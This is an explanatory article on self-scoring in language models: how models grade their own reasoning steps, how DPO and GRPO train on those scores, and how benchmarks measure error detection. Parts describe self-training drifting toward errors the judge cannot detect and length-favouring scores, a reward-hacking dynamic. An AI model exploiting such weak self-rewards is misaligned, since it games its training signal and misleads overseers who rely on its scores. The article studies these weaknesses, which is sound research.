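# How Reliably Language Models Score Their Own Reasoning Steps When They Train on the Scores

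## How a model scores its own reasoning and trains on the scores

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. Current models usually write out their working before they answer a mathematics problem. One unit of that working, such as a line of algebra or a single inference, is called a reasoning step. The sequence of steps before the answer is called a trace.

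Training needs a way to tell good reasoning traces from bad ones. For problems with known answers, an exact checker can do this, meaning a program or answer key that decides correctness without any model's opinion. Many tasks have no such checker, and human marking is slow and expensive. Self-scores are appealing for these tasks. They are scores for a model's reasoning that the model itself gives or that are computed from its own outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly raises its own abilities without continuous human supervision, and self-scores are one ingredient of it. How well self-improvement works depends heavily on how closely the self-scores follow the quality they are meant to measure.

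### One round on an algebra problem

A model trains on its own scores in rounds. In each round, the model generates candidate reasoning and scores it, and training then makes the high-scoring reasoning more likely. The updated model starts the next round.

In this example, a model is solving the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 4, whose solution is x = 5. It has written one step, expanding the bracket to get 3x − 6 = x + 4, and now samples four candidates for the next step. The model then acts as a judge, the usual term for a language model used as an evaluator. Each prompt shows it two candidates, and it picks the better one. Four candidates make six pairs, and each candidate's self-score is the number of comparisons it wins. The last column of the table shows how many of eight continuations from each step reach x = 5, which the judge does not see. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

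| Candidate next step | Valid? | Wins | Continuations reaching x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2x − 6 = 4 | yes | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| B: 2x = 10 | yes | 3 | 8 of 8 |
| C: 2x = −2 | no | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| D: 3x² − 6x = x² + 4x | yes | 0 | 5 of 8 |

B has the most wins and D the fewest, so the procedure stores them as a preference pair, with B labeled "chosen" and D labeled "rejected". A preference pair can also consist of two whole traces for the same problem. The model continues the trace from B, samples candidates for the next step, and repeats this process until it reaches the answer. The procedure then updates the model using pairs from many problems.

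Step D multiplies both sides by x. This is valid, because any solution of the old equation also solves the new one. But the new equation has x = 0 as an extra solution, and a continuation that doesn't test it will give a wrong answer. Step C contains a sign error. The judge still preferred C to D, so the update pushes the model away from the valid step and neither toward nor away from the invalid one. Whether this is a fault in the scores depends on what they were meant to measure.

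### Three meanings of true quality

True quality can mean, first, that the step is valid, which requires it to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions annotated by human experts, counts a step as wrong if it contains a mathematical, logical or conceptual error, or if it omits a condition or justification that the argument needs. Validity is harder to judge after the first mistake. If one step computes x = 2 where it should have found x = 3, the next may apply correct algebra to the wrong number. The experts therefore marked only the earliest wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts the same convention and labels a trace of T steps with the position of its first error, or with T + 1 if it has none.

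A good step can also mean one that makes a right answer likely. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. This depends on both the step and the model that continues from it, so step D would score 8 of 8 with a model that always tests its solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prefer a variant that measures how much the step changes the chance of a correct answer. If the model writes the four candidates equally often, its chance of success before choosing is 22 in 32, or about 0.69. Steps A and B then raise that chance by 0.31, D lowers it by 0.06 and C lowers it by 0.56, which makes D a slightly poor step and C a very poor one.

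The third meaning depends only on whether the final answer is right. It is the easiest to establish and the coarsest, since every step in the trace gets the same verdict. A trace with wrong steps can still reach the right answer. Suppose a model solving 3(x − 2) = x + 4 expands the left side as 3x + 6, which is a sign error. It then moves the 6 across without changing its sign, gets 2x = 4 + 6 = 10, and concludes correctly that x = 5. The two errors cancel, so a check against the answer key marks every step as correct. Equally, if the only mistake is in the last line and makes the answer wrong, all the sound steps before it are marked wrong too.

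Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts in Zheng and colleagues' study found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). The solutions came from twelve open models released in 2024 or earlier, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of them because the annotators could not agree, so the exact shares may not hold for newer models. The rise with difficulty is a more reliable finding because it held for all twelve models.

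### Five sources of self-scores

The most direct way to get a self-score is to ask for one. In the grading form, a prompt sets out criteria and requests a number. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a prompt that awards up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and asks for a short justification before the total. They sampled three grades for each response and averaged them. None of the five points turns on whether an inference holds. Wording matters a great deal: with this prompt their initial model ordered 65.1% of pairs of responses as human raters had, and with another five-point prompt only 26.6%. (Guessing would get about half, so ties presumably explain much of the second figure.) The pairwise form asks which of two candidates is better and counts wins:

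$$\text{score}(s_i)=\sum_{j\neq i} O(s_i,s_j),$$

where $O$ is 1 if the judge prefers $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, who apply this to single steps, chose it because grades for long solutions proved less consistent and agreed less with human judgement.

Token confidence needs no prompt. The model's own probabilities, already computed while it wrote, supply the score. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, put four common versions into one form, an average over the $T$ tokens of a response:

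$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(p_t,y_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token the sampler drew. The versions differ in $g$.

| Version | $g(p_t,y_t)$ | Depends on the token drawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$, the divergence of $p_t$ from the uniform distribution $U$ | no |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | no |
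| Log-probability | $\log p_t(y_t)$ | yes |
| Probability gap | probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up | no |

Steps B and C show why the last column matters. Both begin with "2x =". Suppose the model then gives probability 0.90 to "10" and 0.08 to the minus sign that begins "−2". The log-probability is −0.11 for B's token and −2.53 for C's. The other three measures are identical for both steps at this position, so the error doesn't worsen C's score on them where it occurs, and any difference in those measures has to come from later tokens.

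*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty as the only reward in training. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) involves no training; it averages self-certainty over one reasoning step and keeps the most certain of several proposed steps. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability of the whole response without dividing by length, which tends to favour short responses because extra tokens can only lower the sum. A high score on any of these measures means that the model assigns its text a high probability or concentrates probability on a few options. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that neither sequence likelihood nor entropy is a probability of being correct unless something else links it to correctness.

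Agreement works at the level of answers. The model produces $G$ rollouts, a rollout being one complete solution sampled from the model, and the most common final answer serves as the key:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}\{y_i=a\},\qquad r_i=\mathbb{1}\{y_i=\hat{y}\}.$$

Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. If five of eight rollouts make the sign error in step C and answer x = −1, those five get 1 and the three correct ones get 0. The method relies on mistakes being more scattered than right answers, so it fails where the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

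Continuation share turns the second meaning of true quality into an estimate. From a given step, a model called the completer writes $N$ continuations with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. Shao and colleagues compare these with the correct answer $a^*$ in two ways:

$$\text{soft}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{a_j=a^*\},\qquad \text{hard}=1 \text{ if any } a_j=a^*,\text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Hard labels tend to overrate wrong steps. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, that step has a $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, chance of passing when eight continuations are sampled. Soft labels tend to underrate sound steps on difficult problems, where even a sound step seldom leads to the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues describe both biases. *SCOPE* (2025) compared the two kinds of label for training a separate step-scoring model and found hard labels slightly better, by 0.3 and 1.6 points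 on two tests. It attributes the difference to the low soft labels that correct steps receive on complex problems.

The choice of completer also affects label accuracy. *Athena* (2025) reports that step labels were accurate 78.2% of the time with a weak completer and 83.4% with a strong one. Errors arise because strong models can recover from a wrong step and weak ones can fail after a correct one. Keeping only the labels on which the two completers agreed raised accuracy to 94.1%. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra samples.

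The remaining source compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before training. The score of a step $s$ is

$$r(s)=\beta\sum_{t\in s}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\beta$ is a constant. It measures how far training has raised the probability of the step's tokens. If the two models are identical, every step scores zero, so the ratio holds only such information as training has put there. Yuan, Li and colleagues train on solutions that an answer key has marked right or wrong. They prove that the sum of the ratio up to a given step is a kind of average, over the reference copy's continuations, of the score that the complete solution would get. It lies between the plain average and the maximum, and therefore between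 the soft and the hard estimate, which in their view could soften both biases. But the theorem concerns the score that the two models define between them. It would hold just as well if training had taught them a bad one.

These sources differ in how much they use information from outside the model. Confidence and agreement use none. A judge relies on what it learned in training about good reasoning. Continuation share, as originally proposed, requires an answer key, and becomes a pure self-score only if the majority answer replaces the key. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank evaluation signals with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by program tests, learned judges, and finally a model's confidence and self-consistency. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement tends to follow this order, but present this as a qualitative pattern across the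 literature, not a measured one.

### Measures of reliability

A model that scores its own reasoning can score wrong reasoning as right (false acceptance) or right reasoning as wrong (false rejection). When the model trains on these scores, the errors are called over-reward and under-reward, respectively.

How clean the training data will be depends on the two rates and on the share of steps that are valid to begin with. On easy problems, where 90 steps in 100 are valid, a judge that errs 10% of the time in each direction accepts 81 valid steps and one wrong one. On hard problems, where only 10 in 100 are valid, the same judge accepts nine valid steps and nine wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is wrong. Self-training is most attractive on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where valid steps are rarer and wrong steps therefore make up more of the training data.

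A judge can lower one error rate by raising the other, so evaluations often combine them. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on traces with an error and traces without one, then report the harmonic mean as an F1 score. A judge that passes every trace scores zero. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports F1 scores, out of 100, of 23.8 for a log-probability ratio summed over the whole solution so far and 25.4 for the ratio over the current step alone.

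Calibration depends on the size of the scores, and a calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it reports 0.8. Ranking depends only on their order, and a ranking error occurs when worse reasoning scores above better reasoning, as when the judge put C over D. The usual measure of ranking is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. Jin and colleagues use a related measure, the rank-biserial correlation, which is the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one, minus the probability of the reverse. Good ranking does not imply good calibration, because halving every score ruins calibration but leaves the order unchanged. A judge can also rank well overall but poorly at the top of the scale, which matters for procedures that train on the best-scoring candidate. The final judge of Yuan, Pang and colleagues agreed with people on the order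 of 81.7% of pairs, but people had ranked highest only 43.2% of the responses it gave full marks.

### From scores to an updated model

The commonest way to train on preference pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences. Older methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then trained the language model against it. DPO removes the separate model by means of an algebraic observation. Suppose one wants the highest expected reward $r$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference copy. The optimal model $\pi$ then satisfies

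$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the problem alone. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that an evaluator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that the language model can minimise directly. Write $h(y)=\beta\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ for the log-ratio of a response $y$, and let $y_w$ be the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is then

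$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. When the model trains on steps instead of whole responses, $x$ also includes the earlier steps.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected text. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label, and it shrinks as the model's ranking comes to match the label. The two log-ratios are the same quantity as the fifth kind of self-score, which is why *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO is learning a reward model. The loss uses only the labels from the scoring, so a pair that the judge scored almost equally counts as much as a pair with full marks against zero. The loss also has no term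 that allows for a label being wrong.

Reward-based reinforcement learning uses the scores directly, adjusting the model to maximise the average score of its own rollouts, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference copy. A popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures each rollout's score relative to the mean and spread of the scores for the same problem, then makes above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

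Under either method, a judge's scoring errors therefore do harm only when they raise the score of some reasoning relative to other reasoning for the same problem. Inflating every score by the same amount does no harm.

### The original self-rewarding model

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University turned the idea of one model as both writer and judge into a training method, which they applied to Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded them with the five-point prompt. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, discarded ties, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

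The method worked on general instructions. Over the two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its pairwise agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Responses also more than doubled in average length, which may account for part of the gain in win rate, since evaluators are known to favour longer text. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% before the first round to 59.3% after it and 57.7% after the second.

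The researchers say the results on reasoning were probably weak because the training prompts contained little mathematics. Another possible explanation is that the model was a poor judge of mathematical work, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The model got better at ranking assistants' replies the way people had ranked them, but this is little evidence of whether it could find an error in a piece of algebra.

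## Tests of whether models can find wrong reasoning steps

The direct way to test whether a model can spot faulty reasoning is to give it solutions in which experts have already located the errors and compare its judgments with theirs. The test involves no training, so the judge and the solutions stay fixed.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench is a standard test of whether models can find wrong steps, and contains 3,400 expert-annotated solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics annotated each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. The model being tested receives the problem and the numbered steps, and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. If it rejects a flawed solution but returns the number of a different step,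 that counts as a miss.

The table gives some of the first results, from December 2024. Each figure is an F1 score out of 100.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
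| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every judge did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. Size helped, and so did reasoning at length before the verdict, which only the last two models do. Process reward models, which are trained specifically to score steps, mostly did worse than the better general models. The one from *Math-Shepherd*, trained on continuation shares, averaged 31.5, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels averaged 56.5. They attribute the gap partly to errors in continuation-share labels.

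These scores are now out of date, although *GPRM* (2026), a November paper on a new step scorer, still lists GPT-4o's 61.9 for comparison. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, before using it as a referee. On 200 ProcessBench items from GSM8K and MATH, Opus located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones. Its F1 was about 91, the same as o1-mini's average on those two sets, even though Opus had the reference solutions. Opus plausibly did no better because the labels themselves now limit the scores. It came within one step of the experts' choice in 94 of the 100 flawed solutions, and the experts often disagreed with each other. The first three to label a solution agreed at once on only 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 59% of the flawed MATH ones.

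A test's format can also distort its results. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognized 97.1% of error-free GSM8K solutions as correct but located the first error in only 4.8% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 9.2. GPT-4o scored 79.2 on GSM8K in 2024, so this score is very unlikely to reflect GPT-5's ability. If the prompt and the labels numbered the steps differently, that would produce this pattern, because the "no error" verdicts would still be right while most of the others would be off by one.

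To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o introduce one of eight kinds of fault into fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a large collection of human-labeled steps. The faults include contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular arguments. A ninth category holds correct alternative solutions. The set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, and volunteers who checked a tenth of it approved more than 92% of the changes. PRMBench measures a broader notion of quality than ProcessBench because it also counts redundancy as a fault, and a redundant step can be valid.

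Its score averages two F1 scores, one for spotting faulty steps and one for recognising good ones. The best model in January 2025, a reasoning version of Gemini 2, scored 68.8, and human volunteers scored 83.8. Only about 2.1 steps in 13.4 are faulty, so a judge that approves every step gets roughly 91 for the good steps and 0 for the faulty ones, for an average of about 46. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer did only slightly better, at 47.0.

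Small models have since caught up with that early leader. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite correctly judged 83% of the good steps and 61% of the faulty ones in a 600-item sample, and its two F1 scores averaged 67.5. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same scheme to medical reasoning, where GPT-5.4 led with 75.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7. A specialised medical scorer caught 83.8% of the faulty steps in that test but scored 56.1 overall because it rejected so many good ones.

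*Hard2Verify* (2025) contains proofs written by frontier models, which ProcessBench and PRMBench lack. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 olympiad and Putnam questions, split into 1,860 steps, of which human graders passed 58%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used it as its competition-level test. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey, lists balanced accuracies on Hard2Verify, which weight sound and flawed work equally, so a judge that approved everything would score 50. Identifying the error in a solution was evidently much harder than judging single steps. GPT-5 scored 86.5 on single steps but 70.6 on identifying the error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 and 52.5.

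More recent checkers do better by checking a proof repeatedly or in smaller pieces. The checker in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a trained 35-billion-parameter model, reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. It reached an F1 of 82.1 on difficult proofs, well above GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting. The rule works because a subtle flaw may show up in only some readings, but it also rejects more valid proofs. If each reading independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight readings would reject 34%. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that checks every step against the facts that step relies on. On a small set of research-level proofs chosen for their well-disguised errors, the agent rejected every invalid proof but failed to verify three valid ones.

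### The base-rate trap

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify correct for the mix of right and wrong work, but raw accuracy does not, and it can mislead badly when most steps are sound. In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated 1,000 PRM800K steps as sound or unsound and agreed with human raters on 79.0% of them. The human raters had found 91.6% of the steps sound, so a judge that approved every step would have scored 91.6%.

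LUCID recalibrates such a judge by comparing its verdicts with expert labels on other steps, telling it how far off it was (for instance, that it passes 83.1% of steps when 91.3% are sound), and asking it to grade again. Raw accuracy rose to 85.7%. But accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3% on a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing would be right half the time.

The published accuracies and approval rates are enough to reconstruct what happened to the 1,000 steps.

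| Judge | Unsound steps caught (of 84) | Sound steps rejected (of 916) | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 18 | 144 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 17 | 76 | 85.7% |

Recalibration removed about half of the false rejections but caught no additional errors. The judge passed about four in five unsound steps both before and after. It may do better on outright errors, because the study also counted steps that human raters had called neutral as unsound. The feedback had shifted the judge's threshold but barely changed its ability to tell good steps from bad. In an extreme case, the same feedback raised raw accuracy on a set of web-browsing steps from 10.8% to 97.4%. On a balanced version of that set, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.0%, and the approval rate went from nearly perfect to 38.6 points off.

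The prompt also affects the judge's threshold for rejecting a step. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to act as a strict grader and stop at the first step that is incorrect or makes an unjustified leap. Such wording should increase rejections whether or not it makes the judge better at telling wrong steps from sound ones. If most steps are sound, comparing two prompts by raw accuracy will tend to favour the more lenient one.

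GPT-5-mini also grew stricter as a solution went on. It approved slightly too many steps in the first fifth of a solution, but only 59.9% of steps in the last fifth, where 92.1% were sound. In training, this would matter less to a procedure that compares candidates for the same next step, because they share a position and the extra strictness largely cancels. A procedure that keeps only traces in which every step passes would tend to discard long ones.

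### Why a step's effect is hard to measure

Continuation share measures how often a step leads to the right answer, so it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, but it is hard to estimate precisely. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success before and after individual steps for three reasoning models on five sets of competition problems. With 16 rollouts at each point, they could tell the two chances apart for only 2.3% to 24.0% of steps, depending on the model.

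The reason is that each estimate is a share of a small sample. When the true chance is near one half, the difference between two shares of $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times 0.25/n}$, or about 0.18 for 16 rollouts. A step then has to change the chance of success by about 0.35 before the change stands out from the noise. In one trace that Xiong and colleagues followed closely, the average change was about −0.05. Detecting a change that small four times out of five requires

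$$n\approx\frac{2\times 0.25\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

rollouts at each point, in line with their own figure of roughly 1,600. Over the whole trace, the estimated chance of success fell from 0.89 to 0.19, and yet no single step accounted for a statistically clear part of the fall. The damage was obvious in total and impossible to assign.

Preference pairs compare alternatives for the same step, and these often differ very little. Xiong and colleagues sampled 27 candidate openings for one problem. The median candidate succeeded in 94% of its continuations, and only two succeeded in half or fewer. If two candidates each have a true success rate of 94% and are tested with eight continuations each, their measured rates will differ more than half the time, so one can be labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected" by luck alone. Rejecting the occasional very bad candidate is much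 more realistic than ranking all of them.

In the same data, some trained scorers separated good from bad candidates well across many problems but did poorly among candidates for the same step. Across problems, a scorer can use signs that a problem is hard or that a trace has already gone wrong. These signs do not help when all the candidates share the same problem and earlier steps, as they do in step-level preference pairs.

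### Models looking for their own first error

Most of these tests ask a model to judge solutions it did not write, whereas in self-training it judges its own. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the first wrong step in their own failed solutions, then had them restart from just before that step. For one model, OLMo-3-7B, they compared its choices on programming problems with the first wrong step identified by Claude Opus 4.5, in solutions of about 17 steps. About half of the choices fell at or before this reference step. Restarts from those points produced a correct solution within four attempts 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the model had picked a later step and so kept the error.

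The model's choices clearly carry some information, but the measure behind "about half" is lenient, since a model that always named the first step would score 100%. The model also saw only solutions that had already failed, so it never had to decide whether there was an error. The audited checkpoint had been trained with this procedure, so the results may not apply to a model without that training.

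Theron's main experiment removed the hint. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, stated confidence averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence separated sound from unsound reasoning with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

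Yet these models could often repair an error once the text cast doubt on it. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%, the models recovered more often than when it was 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same edit at a sound step made them abandon good reasoning and lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points. Low confidence therefore helped only at the wrong step, and the models' own confidence gave almost no indication of which step that was.

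### Own errors and other people's errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether authorship itself makes a difference by placing the same error in one of two places. It appears either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers with a new reply. The errors come from three sets: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake; and 448 model-written solutions from PRM800K with genuine mistakes.

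The measure compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered from 59.9% of the GSM8K errors in its own reply and 69.2% of those in the user's message. The first rate is 13% lower than the second in relative terms, and this difference is the model's blind spot. The blind spot was 97% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose model used for comparison.

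Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, compared with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' average by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without it. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, and turning thinking mode on raised it to 84.3%.

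Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The median example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians for two large sets of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that contain corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, so the model presumably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical knowledge.

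The blind spot is a failure to begin checking, and a grading prompt starts the check, so 64.5% is not the rate at which a judge misses its own errors. A grading prompt also presents the model's earlier trace as text to assess, which is more like putting the error in the user's message than leaving it in the model's own response. In a smaller experiment that is closer to self-scoring, Tsui put models' own errors in the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught those errors earlier. For the remaining 90% or so, the models may not have known better, in which case changing the prompt would not help.

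Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025), in *RiddleBench*, asked a model to grade its own reasoning. Their benchmark has 1,737 puzzles about orderings, seating plans, family relations and codes, from practice papers for Indian government exams. They gave QwQ-32B flawed reasoning and asked whether the reasoning was sound. The model flagged 44.1% of the flawed reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 but only 17.3% of its own. Halder and colleagues infer that the model has a strong self-confirmation bias.

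These counts allow for explanations other than bias. QwQ-32B reviewed 768 of its own flawed traces and 648 of DeepSeek-R1's, and it hit the token limit before reaching a verdict in 115 and 69 cases. Excluding those cases changes the detection rates only slightly, from 17.3% to 20% for its own traces and from 44.1% to 49% for DeepSeek-R1's. The choice of puzzles is a more serious problem. QwQ-32B's own flawed traces all come from attempts at which it failed, while DeepSeek-R1's come from puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, some of which QwQ-32B could presumably solve. Suppose QwQ-32B catches 17.3% of errors on puzzles it can't solve and 90% on puzzles it can, regardless of which model wrote the trace. It would then flag 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors if it could solve 37% of the puzzles involved. Each model solved about half of the benchmark, so 37% is quite possible, and the whole gap could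 arise without bias.

The comparison also includes no sound reasoning traces. A judge that was harsher on unfamiliar writing styles would flag more of DeepSeek-R1's correct work as well as more of its errors. Isolating the effect of authorship would require showing the judge sound and flawed traces by both models for the same puzzles, and sorting the puzzles by whether the judge can solve them.

Format could explain Tsui's result as well. Moving the error from the model's reply to the user's message changes both who seems to have written it and whether the model is continuing a reply or starting a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two changes, and so refers to conversational role instead of authorship.

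A subtler artefact affects studies that infer error detection from better answers after a revision. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, had models answer a question, review the answer and revise it. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta_{\text{content}}+\Delta_{\text{recovered}}+\Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The content part covers cases where the scoring program could read both the first answer and the revision. The recovered part is the gain from cases where it could read only the revision, and the lost part is the drop from cases where it could read only the first answer. If a model runs out of tokens before stating its result and then states it in the revision, accuracy goes up even though the model has corrected nothing.

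In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable first answers were reasonably common, these format effects outweighed the content effect. Chen, Qu and Wang also took reasoning that the models had already written and forced it to end in a readable answer. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. In a small test, two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed no content effect in any of five combinations, even though accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 27.5 points. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did change the substance of their answers, often for the worse.

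Format repair probably doesn't explain the blind spot itself. In Tsui's simplest set, the model's reply already contains a complete, readable wrong answer, and Tsui found similar results with other token limits. The need to test sound work also applies here. Self-Correction Bench contains only errors, so its success with "Wait" doesn't show how often the same word would make a model abandon a right answer. Theron's edits at sound steps suggest that this harm can be large.

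Current evidence suggests that models without reasoning training seldom check their own text unprompted, and that small models often can't identify their errors even when asked. It doesn't yet prove that a judge is more lenient toward errors in its own reasoning than toward equally difficult errors by another model.

### When the solutions stop being fixed

In self-training, the judge's verdicts influence which solutions the model writes next, so the judge's error rate can change even if the judge doesn't. In an invented example, 30% of a model's solutions are valid, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways and 1% are wrong in a way the judge never detects. The judge accepts 90% of the valid solutions, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones and all of the undetected ones. On a fixed test with this mix, it accepts 6% of wrong solutions, which looks respectable. If training makes the model reproduce the mix of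 solutions the judge accepted, then after one round the judge accepts about 26% of wrong solutions, because the errors it can't detect make up a larger share of them.

| | Valid solutions | Unnoticed kind of error | Wrong solutions that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1.0% | 6% |
| After one round | 86% | 3.2% | 26% |
| After two rounds | 95% | 3.9% | 86% |

The solutions get much better, but the judge becomes nearly useless for finding the remaining errors. In a fixed test, one solution in a hundred would contain the kind of error the judge misses, and the test might well include none. In real self-training the judge also changes, so some training studies remeasure its accuracy between rounds. Yang and colleagues warn that the final evaluation is circular if it uses a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the reward.

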